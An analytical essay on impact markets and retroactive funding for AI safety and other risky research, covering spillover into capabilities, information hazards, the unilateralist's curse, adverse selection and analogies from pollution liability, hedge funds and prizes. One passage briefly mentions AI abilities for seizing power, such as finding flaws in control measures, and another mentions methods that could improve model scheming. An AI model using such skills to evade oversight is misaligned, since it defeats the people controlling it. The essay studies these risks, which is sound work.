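Later studies have made the benchmarks look even less reliable. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Tests meant to measure the same safety property often ranked the models quite differently. One popular test of social bias, the accuracy version of BBQ, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. It is often the only bias test companies report when they release a model.

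*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four tests for AI agents, which are models that take actions as well as answering questions. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's behaviour and decides whether it was unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, better than five of the 21 real models. Another result shows how small samples can mislead. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks on a second test, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02.

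Models can also become more capable without becoming much safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared how readily models turn to dangerous behaviour with how highly users rate them in general, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety on this measure and general quality.

All of these studies compare finished models, so they can't reveal spillover, which is the effect of a piece of research on the models that companies build afterwards. People who need a figure for spillover have had to assume one. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how to divide computing power between safety and other uses. To test the model, it assumes a spillover of 0.2 in the scenarios that include it. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) treats a closely related research question as open, namely how often methods that stop models from making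 things up also make them better at scheming.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) goes further and proposes a fund that would pay only for projects below a set correlation with capability, measured as Ren and colleagues measured it. This would at least make it harder to win money for a larger model. But the correlation is a property of the test, so the fund could learn little from it about how engineers will use a particular project's results. The interpretability findings that helped the creators of Hungry Hungry Hippos could easily have passed such a check, if a suitable test had existed.

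### Small, inevitable or worth the price

Many safety researchers think the worry about spillover is exaggerated. In 2026 they argued about it in the comments on *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a LessWrong post about whether to make AI systems better at the kinds of thinking that alignment research needs, such as philosophy. The post's author feared that the same improvements would help AI systems design better AI. Alignment research and AI design both suffer when models reason badly about messy questions with no answer key.

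The most detailed reply argued that any such spillover would be small. AI companies already put enormous effort into making models better at AI research, so a few outsiders can add little. Improvements in one area also often don't carry over to others. Somebody who speaks Ainu, a rare language of Japan, could make models much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making them better at debating ethics in general. The post's author countered that asking models to "think step by step" began as a simple trick for getting better answers, then inspired new training methods and improved performance on many kinds of task. The reply accepted this case but called it an exception.

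The same reply suggested that safety researchers were worrying about the wrong skills. They can hardly affect the abilities companies are already racing to improve, but they could have a large effect on abilities that would help an AI seize power and that companies have little reason to train, such as finding flaws in the measures meant to control it. On this view, a retro funder should look most closely at projects that teach models skills nobody else is teaching them.

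Others accept that a piece of safety research sped up AI but say that someone else would soon have done the same work. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects that speeding up work on a potentially disastrous technology should require much better evidence than people usually give. *What just happened?* observes that people have used similar reasoning to justify speeding up almost every part of AI development. Each person assumes that something else, such as the supply of chips, will limit progress later, and then another safety researcher finds a reason to speed that up too.

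The argument that a method would have been developed anyway discounts its benefits as well as its harms. Habryka complained that people who called human feedback inevitable also argued that their own work on it made a difference. If a researcher developed the method a year before anyone else would have, she deserves credit for a year of its benefits and blame for a year of its harms. A retro funder will overpay if it rewards her for all the method's benefits but excuses the harms as inevitable.

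The safety benefits may also justify some spillover. Christiano thought it was hard to study the difficult alignment problems without first putting basic solutions into practice, and he would have accepted some acceleration for that. His position is reasonable, but it depends on the amounts of acceleration and safety progress, which nobody has measured. Even if he is right, the foundation has no reason to leave acceleration out of its calculations. If the lie detector does $500,000 of good and its side effects do $200,000 of harm, the project may still be worth doing, but the result is worth $300,000.

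Safety research could have harmful side effects even if it never made models more capable. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could help censors, points out that the techniques that stop a model from explaining how to make weapons can also stop it from discussing politics, and says documented cases of misuse are already appearing. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that careful companies will adopt new safety methods and slow down, which would leave a more reckless company in the lead. This second argument depends on several assumptions about how companies will behave, and the author presents it as plausible only if readers accept all of them.

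### Information hazards

Spreading true information can sometimes cause harm or help someone to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this risk an "information hazard" in 2011.

Virologists faced this problem in 2011, when two laboratories, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. The researchers wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic and which natural changes would be a warning sign. That December, an American government advisory board recommended that the journals leave out key details. The board changed its mind in spring 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both papers appeared that year.

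A funder judging this research would have to consider two dangers separately. The first is that the virus could have escaped from a laboratory. If it didn't, that was a near miss, which the funder could investigate by checking the safety records. The second is that somebody could misuse the papers, even decades later. This is a delayed harm with no end date, so the absence of misuse so far is only weak evidence that publishing them was safe.

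Existing controls mostly apply while research or its publication can still be stopped. Editors of leading scientific journals agreed in 2003 that they would sometimes change or reject a paper if its potential harm outweighed its benefits. In May 2025 a White House order paused federal funding for the most dangerous research of this type until officials could write a new policy. A retro funder decides only after the experiment, and usually after publication, but the hope of its money may have encouraged both.

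In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. They feared that immune systems would fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had hoped to create mirror cells themselves. The group recommended that nobody create them without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and thought that doing so would probably not be possible for at least ten years.

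The scientists based this warning on what is already known about immunity and ecology, not on an accident. A few years earlier, a foundation assessing a successful step towards a mirror cell could have seen excellent chemistry with possible uses in medicine. It could have waited five years for signs of harm and found none, because the harm would begin only if somebody built a complete mirror cell.

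Ofer's main example of a hazardous publication in AI is a forum post with a powerful insight about how to build artificial general intelligence. Its author can't normally make money from such a post, but with an impact market it could be worth a fortune. Another commenter objected that anyone with an idea like that could already start a company, and that moderators could take a dangerous post down. Ofer replied that moderators would find it very hard to tell whether such a post was harmful, and that removing a brilliant one could draw more attention to it. He was confident that almost all alignment researchers would agree that if such a post did transform the world, there would be at least a 10% chance that the effect was extremely harmful. The commenter said Ofer had changed their mind.

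The 10% is Ofer's judgement of what other people would say, not a survey result. But his argument requires only a modest chance of extreme harm, because an investor would count that harm as zero.

Even people trying to prevent harm can create an information hazard. Ofer imagined somebody publishing a list of the most dangerous virology experiments to get them stopped. The list might work, or it might give ideas to someone who wants to cause harm. Critics face the same difficulty, since publicly calling a colleague's experiment dangerous draws attention to it. They may therefore stay quiet about the most dangerous projects, and a retro funder that searches for public criticism before paying, as one commenter recommended, may find the least criticism of those projects.

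Drescher's team faced a mild version of this problem in its own contest. One member thought the riskiest entry was probably an article on the future of nuclear war, because it might give ideas to people who wanted to do harm. He had not yet read it closely, but thought it could also be the most valuable entry.

Drescher considers harmful posts rare. She can usually think of few ways a typical forum post could do damage, and she expects social norms and the police to block most of those. But most posts have little effect of any kind, so Ofer could still be right about work that might prevent a catastrophe. Retroactive rewards are largest for the few posts that turn out to matter, and Drescher's experience of typical posts is a poor guide to those.

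## Which projects and funders a reward scheme selects

The lie-detector example has only one foundation, so the certificate is worth whatever that foundation will pay. A larger scheme would have many possible buyers, and careful buyers would have surprisingly little influence on which projects go ahead.

### The most generous buyer sets the price

Suppose twenty foundations look at the malaria drug after it has worked. Nineteen of them know that it had a one-in-four chance of causing cancer, and refuse to pay anything. The twentieth sees a country without malaria and is willing to pay $5 million. The investor may have to bargain with this single buyer, but will profit from any price above $1 million. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt make the general point that a certificate's price follows the most that any future retro funder will pay, so prudent funders do little to offset imprudent ones. The nineteen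 can't push the price down by betting against the certificate either. If the price correctly forecasts what the twentieth foundation will pay, anyone who bets on a lower one will lose money on average.

Ofer used OpenAI as an example, imagining that everyone in effective altruism thought founding it was a mistake, though Ofer did not claim that it was. If investors saw a 10% chance that some future retro funder would pay $1 billion for its certificates, plus interest for the wait, the certificates would be worth about $100 million immediately. That money could have helped to found the company even though nobody thought doing so was a good idea.

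A commenter suggested publishing an early warning to retro funders not to pay for OpenAI even if it turned out well. How much this would help depends on how the 10% chance of payment is spread among possible buyers. If twenty possible buyers each have about a 0.5% chance of paying, persuading ten of them never to buy would roughly halve the price. If the whole 10% comes from one enthusiast, persuading the other nineteen would not affect the price.

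Drescher's team expected very few investors to put significant money into a project unless major retro funders had already said they wanted that kind of work. The evidence so far supports this. In early 2024 Manifund ran a certificate market in which five grant programmes had agreed in advance to act as retro funders, and investors still put in only about $50,000, spread over 12 projects. But Ofer worried about a much larger market. If investors expected retro funders to spend billions of dollars in five years' time, buying into many risky projects would make sense.

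A market of that size would also reward people for finding generous buyers. In *Impact Markets*, Alexander expects investors to seek influence over large foundations, much as defence contractors do with the American military. Since one buyer is enough, they could concentrate on whichever foundation was easiest to persuade, or recruit a new one. Choosing the first retro funders carefully may therefore achieve little if anyone can join later. Drescher's team replied that anybody with money and a large Twitter following can already offer a reward for anything, including instructions for growing viruses. Ofer didn't see how this made launching a market a better idea, since most of its users would not have looked for rewards on Twitter.

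Alexander wanted many retro funders because an investor in a malaria project should not lose everything when one foundation hires a more cautious chief executive or loses interest in tropical diseases. But having a variety of funders also protects an investor in a harmful project if one foundation finds out about the harm.

### The unilateralist's curse

A harmful project can find a buyer even if no funder is unusually careless. Suppose 20 careful funders consider the same harmful project, and each has an independent 5% chance of approving it by mistake. The chance that all 20 reject it is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one approves it is about 64%. With five funders, that chance would be about 23%, and with fifty, about 92%.

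Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem. It arises when several well-meaning people can each start something that affects everyone. If each of N people has a chance p of wrongly thinking it a good idea, the chance that somebody goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

In this model, nobody is selfish or biased, and each person's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error. As the group grows, the average estimate becomes more accurate, but the highest estimate rises further above the truth, and whether the project happens depends on the highest estimate. If a project's true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error, a single person has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good project. In a group of five, the chance that at least one person makes this mistake is 58%.

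One of their historical cases is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. The case shows that one person can be enough to cause such damage, but not whether anyone else had considered importing rabbits and decided against it. A commenter on the 2022 post complained that arguments from the unilateralist's curse were almost entirely hypothetical and had stifled new projects.

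The 64% figure assumes that the funders make mistakes independently. If all 20 relied on the same expert, they would all make the same mistakes, and the chance of at least one approval would be 5%. AI safety funders know each other and read many of the same things, so the true figure for them is between 5% and 64%. It would rise if a market attracted funders from outside that group.

The calculation also assumes that people act on their first impression. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* examines what happens when they also consider why others haven't acted. In one example, 15 researchers each decide whether to publish a paper that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. Each has a private impression that is right 75% of the time. If everyone with a favourable impression publishes, a harmful paper has a 98.7% chance of appearing. But a thoughtful researcher will notice that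 her decision matters only if the other 14 stay silent, which suggests that many of them have doubts. When all 15 reason like this, a researcher with a favourable impression publishes only about 15% of the time. The chance that a harmful paper appears then falls to about 43%, but there is an 18% chance that a beneficial one never does.

Grantmakers can protect themselves with the same reasoning or by asking each other. An investor has no reason to do either, because the investor can sell to the one funder who misjudges a harmful project.

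### Why luck makes it worse

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt argued that retroactive rewards make the curse much worse, because they add uncertainty about the outcome to disagreement among funders.

Suppose the malaria project is so obviously dangerous that each of 20 grantmakers has only a 1% chance of approving it. The chance that at least one does so is 18%. Now suppose the same 20 people are retro funders, and each has a 30% chance of buying the certificate if the drug works, partly because a risk looks smaller once people know that nothing went wrong. If the drug does work, at least one of them will almost certainly buy. The drug has a 75% chance of working, so the investor has about a 75% chance of being paid.

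In ordinary markets, people with extreme and mistaken opinions eventually lose their money and leave. One commenter thought this offered little reassurance when the danger is a rare catastrophe that no one in the market has experienced.

### Projects that no grantmaker chose

Some projects that receive retroactive rewards would have gone ahead anyway, with or without a grant. Those that depend on the rewards are projects that no grantmaker chose to fund, and Ofer thinks this makes them more likely than others to be net-negative.

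Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, warns new grantmakers that their money makes a difference only where nobody else wanted to fund the project, and that the other funders may have known of a good reason not to. Grantmakers call this adverse selection. Stein-Perlman recommends asking the other funders for their reasons, but these are sometimes secret.

*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) describes several reasons for rejecting projects at the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on catastrophic risks. One application was impressively worded and had a few endorsements, but the fund's managers couldn't tell how the work differed from research on AI capabilities. In another case, a different grantmaker reported serious doubts about the competence of a project's leader, who wanted to work in a sensitive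 field. The fund often keeps such reasons private, so an outsider sees only a promising project without funding.

Some donors told one of the fund's managers that they had supported projects because they were confident the fund would also support them, but more slowly. The fund had already rejected several of those projects. These donors were betting on a later funder's opinion, as investors in certificates do.

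Most projects are rejected for less alarming reasons. According to Linch, the main one is that the likely results don't justify the cost. He also recalls that while he was still looking into some mild concerns about an applicant, another grantmaker provided the money, and as far as he could later tell, none of his concerns came true. Alexander's grants programme, ACX Grants, could fund only 38 of 656 applications, so rejection by itself barely changes the odds that a project is harmful. If 20 of the 656 had been harmful and he had rejected all 20, harmful projects would have made up 3.0% of all applications and 3.2% of the rejected ones.

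The odds change when investors choose from the rejected projects, because they look for a chance of spectacular success and ignore possible harm. If they financed the 40 of the 618 rejected projects with the most exciting possible results, and all 20 harmful projects were among them, half of what they financed would be harmful. A modest project may be unfunded only because grantmakers ran out of money. When every grantmaker has refused a project that could obviously achieve something enormous, there is more reason to suspect a problem with it.

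Manifund's market in early 2024 was open only to projects that had applied to that year's ACX Grants and not received a direct grant. Manifund described this selection as "both advantageous and adverse", because the obviously good projects had already received direct grants, but it considered some of the remaining projects fantastic even though they had not looked so at first glance. Manifund had not yet found a case in which certificates led to better funding decisions.

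### What a $10 million pledge gains and loses

Ofer compared a promise to buy $10 million of certificates in five years with $10 million of grants. Ofer first argued that the projects investors would finance under the promise had some value, but less than the projects the grants would have supported. Ofer later settled on the guess that the investors' projects had negative value.

X is also likely to be smaller. Investors who want an average profit of 25%, as in the lie-detector example, will spend only $8 million now in the hope of receiving $10 million later. If every project costs $100,000, they will fund 80 projects, whereas $10 million in grants would fund 100.

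Now suppose that the average grant does $150,000 of good, harms included, so that the 100 grants are worth $15 million. Suppose also that investors are twice as good at choosing, so that their harmless projects do $300,000 of good on average. If all 80 are harmless, they are worth $24 million, and the promise is clearly an improvement. It takes only a few harmful projects to reverse this:

| Average net harm from each harmful project | Share of harmful projects at which X is worth no more than Y |
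|---|---|
| $500,000 | 14% |
| $5 million | 2.1% |
| $50 million | 0.2% |

At an average harm of $5 million, the scheme could be worthwhile with one harmful project among the 80, but not with two. Better investors would help only to a limited extent. Even if their harmless projects were ten times as good as the average grant, the scheme would be worse than grants once 2.5% of the projects were harmful, assuming harmful ones did $50 million of damage.

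Defenders of impact markets reply that investors would find good projects that large foundations miss, and Stein-Perlman agrees that in some neglected areas "amazing opportunities get dropped". This is a strong reason to expect the harmless projects in X to be valuable. It also weakens the argument from adverse selection, since other funders can't have rejected a project they never saw. But Linch points out that a new funder usually can't tell whether others overlooked a project, rejected it for bad reasons or rejected it for good ones.

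Another reply is that existing grantmakers could also use the market. They could be early buyers of certificates in projects they considered good, so most of Y would still go ahead. Ofer answered that the additional projects would still be ones these grantmakers would not otherwise have funded. If both points are right, the scheme loses less of Y, but X is no better than before.

The strongest disagreement is about the relative size of the best and worst results. In the comments on Linch's post, Austin Chen of Manifund compared a good charitable funder to an early investor in start-ups, who can afford 99 failures if the hundredth company is Facebook. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, replied that such an investor can lose only the money, whereas a charitable funder might pay for somebody who handles dangerous information badly. Chen accepted this, but thought its importance depended on the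 numbers, and gave two examples of 100 projects:

- In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 and the rest about zero, for a total of +600.
- In the second, two projects are worth +1,000, three are worth −1,000 and the rest about zero, for a total of −1,000.

In the first example, a screening process that stopped all four harmful projects would add 400. But if it had more than a 40% chance of also stopping the one great success, no screening would be better. In the second example, even a screening process that stopped every project would be an improvement. Chen's intuition was that the real world is more like the first example, because the best projects do much more good than the worst ones do harm, and often don't look promising at the start. He mentioned that the start-up programme Y Combinator had turned down his own prediction market, Manifold, before Alexander gave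 it a grant.

That intuition is plausible for a prediction market, but harder to defend for AI. In *Being an individual alignment grantmaker*, a designer of certificate markets expected the current designs to make the alignment problem worse on the whole. Progress in AI consists largely of knowledge and software that anyone can use once they exist. Such markets are meant to fund these public goods, so their investors would be very interested in speeding AI up. A retro funder who simply likes useful software could pay generously for the certificates. However, a commenter on the 2022 post hoped that successful markets would greatly improve education, health and people's ability to cooperate, and so leave humanity better prepared for many dangers.

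Whether large retroactive rewards would do better than grants depends on how much better investors are than grantmakers at finding good projects, what share of the projects investors finance could do serious harm, how large that harm would be on average, and how many harmful projects grantmakers already fund by mistake. Manifund's trials give a little discouraging evidence about investors' skill, but nobody has measured the other three. Ofer thinks that usually no one can reliably judge whether an attempt to reduce catastrophic risk did more good than harm, and gives the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. Until someone can, the case for large retroactive rewards is good where a failed project only wastes money, but weak where even one project in fifty might do millions of dollars of damage.

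### Paying the people who build the market

People who build reward schemes face the same incentive if they hope to sell the credit later. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt listed decisions it could distort, including whether to launch a market, whom to invite as a retro funder, which certificates to delete and what to tell participants.

If a rich but careless funder asked to join a certificate market, accepting would raise prices, attract investors and make the market builder's own credit more valuable. Refusing would cost the builder money, and the people it protected would never know they had been protected. Closing a market would be even harder, because its users may have spent years of work on certificates that would become worthless.

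Ofer and Cotton-Barratt proposed that donors pay only in advance for work that leads to impact markets. To support this, they wanted retro funders to promise never to buy credit for that work, at least if it was done before someone had robustly solved the problem of harmful projects. They also wanted other people in effective altruism to disapprove of anyone who tried to sell such credit. A builder on a fixed grant would then earn the same that year whether or not the careless funder joined.

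Drescher's team had already accepted contest entries about impact markets and didn't want to break its promise to those entrants, but it was ready to exclude such work in future. It also said it would never enter a contest it was judging. It objected to a complete ban because it had begun to reward people for solving problems in impact markets, which it considered an important safety measure. The objection is reasonable, since an outsider who notices a flaw is unlikely to have a grant for finding it. A fixed fee for each confirmed flaw would preserve most of the benefit and wouldn't have to grow with the market.

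Paying in advance reduces the conflict but does not remove it. A platform that depends on grants will need another one, and it can raise money more easily if its market is growing than if it has just turned away a rich customer. But the builder has much less to gain from growth than if they could sell the credit for a market that handles billions of dollars.

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also asked that nobody launch an impact market without at least weak agreement among effective altruists. The unilateralist's curse applies to the market itself, because if nine of ten teams decide that launching one is too dangerous, the tenth can still go ahead. Drescher's team had launched its market before seeing this request. The team replied that it did not know how to measure weak agreement, but would welcome a way to obtain it before the next round of prizes.

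## Comparison with companies, fund managers and existing prizes

People start companies every day without seeking a wider community's agreement. A company's investors can make many times their money if it succeeds, and they lose only their stake if it does harm. One reader of *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* therefore asked how impact markets differed from ordinary start-up funding. The reader argued that business already pays people to take large risks and has no special mechanism to stop companies from doing great harm, so requiring one for charities was "an isolated demand for rigor". Pollution and labour laws restrain companies, but they would also apply to a charity that sold certificates. The reader expected impact markets to do better than business, because the final buyers of certificates would at least be trying to do good.

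This problem arises even when funders have good intentions, as with the foundation that pays $5 million for the malaria drug and gets exactly what it pays for. Ofer replied that certificates would finance harmful projects that nobody can currently get rich from, such as an aggressive campaign to recruit people into effective altruism. Ofer added that where ordinary investors would back a project anyway, the comparison with business gives no special reason to launch an impact market.

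They also disagreed about financial incentives in general. Ofer thought that if an existential catastrophe happens, there is a substantial chance that people following their financial incentives will have caused it, and did not want to give such incentives more influence. The reader answered that people will always follow them, so it is best to build a market that pays people for doing good. This aim is sensible, but a market that doesn't account for harm shares one of the main faults of the system it is meant to improve on.

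### What shareholders can lose

Another reader compared impact markets to limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose the money they put into a company but don't have to pay its remaining debts. Under the earlier rule of full liability, a person who owned a $300,000 house and put $10,000 into a chemical company could lose the house if the factory exploded. With limited liability, they can lose only the $10,000.

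*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) summarises the benefits economists see in limited liability. Shareholders don't have to watch managers so closely, and they can spread their savings over many companies without risking everything on each one. The reader thought impact markets might have similar benefits, because people may also invest too little in new ideas for charities. But the reader accepted that making it less risky to start a project might be a mistake when the project could cause a global catastrophe.

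Limited liability protects the shareholders but not the company, which can lose everything it owns. Suppose a company develops Alexander's malaria drug and still has $20 million after paying for the work. If the drug causes cancer, the victims sue and take all of it. A 25% chance of losing $20 million costs $5 million on average, which is more than the $2.75 million expected profit, so the company will refuse the project. A company with only $5 million left would lose $1.25 million on average and go ahead. If A is what the company has left to lose, and the courts award full damages whenever it can pay them, the project is profitable when

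p × B − c > (1 − p) × min(H, A),

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm and the company's remaining wealth. With Alexander's numbers, any company with more than $11 million to lose will stay away.

A new charity or start-up usually has little left if its project fails, so its investors are in almost the same position as a certificate holder. To this extent, the readers were right that business already works this way. But an established company has much more to lose if someone can prove in court that it caused the damage.

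Cotton-Barratt replied that most start-ups do something that "scales if it's good and stops if it's bad", and that people they harm can sue. A company whose new heater catches fire will hear about it after selling a few hundred, long before it sells ten million. He was more worried about activities that do lasting harm even if nobody continues or expands them. A researcher who publishes a dangerous method can stop work the next day, but other people still have the method. He was more open to certificate markets for work that people can repeat and expand gradually.

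This describes many start-ups well, but companies can also do harm long before anyone stops them. Hooker Chemical dumped industrial waste in Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York. Chemicals seeped out, and in 1978 President Carter ordered an evacuation. The cleanup took 21 years and cost $400 million.

### Polluters and bankers with less at stake

Congress responded to Love Canal in 1980 with a law, usually known as Superfund, that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. The average clean-up costs $43 million, which is more than some polluters have. If a bankrupt polluter is a subsidiary of a larger company, the government may try to collect from the parent.

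Federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company was liable for the cost of cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. In seven of the eleven regional circuits that Akey and Appel studied, a parent might have to pay if it controlled its subsidiary or, in some of those circuits, if it merely had the power to. In the other four, it normally didn't have to pay unless it had abused the legal separation between the two companies. In 1998 the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*. The ruling suddenly reduced the risk of liability for parents in the first seven circuits but changed little for parents in the other four.

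Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups of circuits from 1994 to 2003, using data on 6,953 parent companies and accounting for differences between owners and between chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parent companies had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than expected from the comparison.

Output and employment barely changed, so the rise in pollution did not come from higher production. But plants became 15–17% less likely to modify equipment or processes to reduce pollution, which is the same behaviour as skipping the final safety trial for the malaria drug.

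The increase came mainly from the subsidiaries least able to pay for a clean-up, but also from companies whose executives earned more when the share price became more volatile. Such pay rises a lot when the company does very well and falls less when it does badly, so it roughly resembles a retroactive reward. Investors seem to have understood what the ruling was worth, because shares in the most exposed parent companies rose by about 1% around the time of the court hearing.

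A 2008 ruling involving the company Apex Oil later changed incentives in the other direction. It made it harder for bankrupt companies to escape some clean-up costs, which left less money for their lenders. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) found that lenders then charged more for loans, and that companies releasing the chemicals in question polluted less. Together, the results of the two rulings make it much more likely that liability itself caused the changes.

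In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) studied bankers in nineteenth-century New England who could owe money personally if their banks failed. A banker's creditors could normally also take the property his wife had brought to the marriage. New laws protected the wife's property, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect. For example, a banker with $10,000 whose wife brought $20,000 could lose $30,000 if they had married before the law, but only $10,000 if they had married after it.

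Between 1867 and 1880, banks whose managers had married after such a law passed borrowed more relative to their capital and took longer to admit losses. They made more risky and fraudulent loans and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873–1878. Men who married later were probably younger, which might explain some of this. But the effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most, which youth alone would not easily explain.

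None of these three studies involved research or charity, and none found anything close to a catastrophe. The 5–9% increase in one kind of pollution is modest, but other laws regulating waste at working plants may have limited it. Few such laws apply to safety research. The studies do make it hard to argue that respectable people ignore these incentives, since many of the bankers were presumably respected in their communities and still took more risks when they had less to lose.

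### Ten good years with no skill

Fund managers resemble the recipients of retroactive rewards even more closely. Many hedge funds charge about 2% a year of the money they manage, plus 20% of any profits above a benchmark. If the fund collapses, the manager loses future fees but usually keeps the fees already collected.

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how a manager with no skill can take advantage of this. Suppose that a skilled manager turns $100 into $110 every year and that bank deposits pay no interest. An unskilled manager starts with $100 of a client's money and sells a promise to pay $110 if the stock market falls below a certain level. If the chance of such a fall is one in eleven, a fair price for the promise is $10. The manager now has $110 in the bank, enough to keep the promise.

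In ten years out of eleven the market stays above that level, and the client sees a 10% profit. In the eleventh, the manager has to pay out the full $110 and the client loses everything. The average result is 10/11 × $110 = $100, so the manager has added nothing. But repeating the trick produces a splendid record for as long as the fund survives:

| Years | Chance that the fund has survived | Value if it has | Average value |
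|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | $110 | $100 |
| 5 | 62% | $161 | $100 |
| 10 | 39% | $259 | $100 |
| 20 | 15% | $673 | $100 |

If 100 unskilled managers did this independently, about 39 of them would have ten perfect years, with exactly the same returns as the skilled manager. A client who sees only the returns can't tell them from the skilled manager. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), the published version of Foster and Young's work, proves that no formula that sets pay by returns alone can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones.

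Foster and Young considered a $100 million fund over ten years, with safe bonds paying 5% a year and a skilled manager earning 10% on top of that. The skilled manager would collect more than $80 million in fees, and an unskilled imitator could expect more than $40 million. The imitator's clients would receive an average of about 0.4% a year after fees, compared with the 5% they could have earned by buying the bonds.

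Paying the bonus later does not remove the incentive, because the reward for surviving grows as the chance of surviving falls. In Foster and Young's example, a manager who has to wait ten years for the 20% bonus receives $43.3 million if the fund is still there. The working paper calls this the expected payment, but the fund has a 38.6% chance of surviving that long, so the average is about $16.7 million. With the annual 2% fees added, that is still generous pay for a manager with no skill. The published version also concludes that clawbacks, which let clients recover earlier bonuses, do not remove the incentive.

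A more surprising result is that even a deposit may not help. Suppose each manager has to put up $50, which the clients keep if the fund collapses. The skilled manager could have earned $5 by investing that money, so will take the job only for a bonus above $5. The imitator gets the bonus with a chance of 10/11 and loses the $50 with a chance of 1/11. This is profitable if

10/11 × bonus > 1/11 × $50,

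which again means a bonus above $5. A bigger deposit raises both figures equally, so any contract that keeps out the imitators also keeps out the skilled managers.

The result about deposits probably does not extend to charitable projects, because it depends on the skilled manager being able to earn an exceptional return on the $50 elsewhere. A careful AI safety researcher has no such alternative, so a deposit would cost her only ordinary interest, while a reckless researcher would often lose the deposit itself.

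The result about records is more relevant. A retro funder that sees only a list of successes is like the client with a table of returns. The seller of twenty malaria drugs can offer it fifteen excellent projects, and a careful charity with fifteen harmless ones could look the same. Foster and Young's solution is for clients to learn what a manager does with their money, and a retro funder would similarly have to find out how people carried out their projects.

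The comparison has limits. Foster and Young's proof relies on financial markets where a manager can buy or sell almost any gamble at a fair price, and nobody sells research projects with such exact odds. On the other hand, a fund's collapse shows up in its clients' accounts, while a project that sped up a dangerous technology might never be recorded as a failure.

The imitator may also be sincere. Foster and Young point out that clients do equally badly if the manager believes they can beat the market but has only been lucky so far. An honest researcher could likewise think that a run of near misses showed good judgement.

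Some evidence suggests that real funds earn money from hidden risks. *Tail risk and hedge fund returns* (2012) found that funds that lose value when the risk of a crash is high earn over 6% a year more than funds protected against it. The paper interprets much of hedge funds' returns as payment for selling insurance against disasters. Funds that did worst in the 1998 crisis also did predictably worse in 2007–2008. Selling this insurance can be a legitimate business, so the figures do not show how many managers lacked skill.

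### How much a clean record of prizes can show

Drescher's team argued that prizes have long rewarded results without regularly causing catastrophes. They added that committees that award research prizes outside effective altruism are probably not always sophisticated enough for contestants to trust them to judge projects by their ex ante value. Even a mistaken belief that a committee would reward a reckless project gives people a reason to start one. The team suggested that if the incentive were as dangerous as Ofer and Cotton-Barratt feared, there should have been more disasters.

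How reassuring this is depends on the number of prizes and the size of the possible disaster. If each prize has a chance q of leading to a disaster, the chance that n prizes in a row cause none is

(1 − q)^n.

Suppose people have offered 300 comparable prizes without a disaster. If each prize had a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%, so the true figure is probably lower. But if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance, the chance of seeing none would be 74%, so 300 prizes aren't enough to rule that out. It would take about 3,000 prizes without a disaster to make a one-in-a-thousand risk look as unlikely as a 1% risk does after 300. If a disaster costs $1 billion, even a one-in-a-thousand risk has an expected cost of $1 million per prize, which is more than many prizes are worth.

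The prizes also have to be comparable. Ofer observed that there seemed to be no large retroactive funding for work on existential risks created by humans, so there are almost no comparable prizes for that work.

People might also fail to recognise the harm. If a prize had encouraged a paper that brought powerful AI six months closer, historians of prizes would probably count it as a success. Nobody would be left to record a prize that caused human extinction, so the lack of such cases is no evidence that prizes can't cause it.

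The team said that abandoning impact markets because of their risks would be like abandoning self-driving cars because somebody can fool them by tampering with street signs. Ofer thought the comparison would work better if the cars themselves risked a terrible accident to arrive sooner. A certificate market rewards ordinary participants for taking risks, so the danger exists even without a saboteur.

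### Iron off Haida Gwaii

Carbon credits are a closer test of the worry because they are payments for a result. A project that removes carbon dioxide can sell credits for it, and the price of a credit cannot fall below zero even if the project damages something else.

In the summer of 2012, the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation scattered about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific near Haida Gwaii, islands off British Columbia. The village council of Old Massett had created the company, and an American businessman, Russ George, was its chief scientist. The iron was supposed to feed a bloom of plankton, which would feed young salmon and absorb carbon dioxide. The two aims conflicted because, as Scientific American's *Pacific Ocean Hacker Speaks Out* explained, animals that eat the plankton release the carbon dioxide again.

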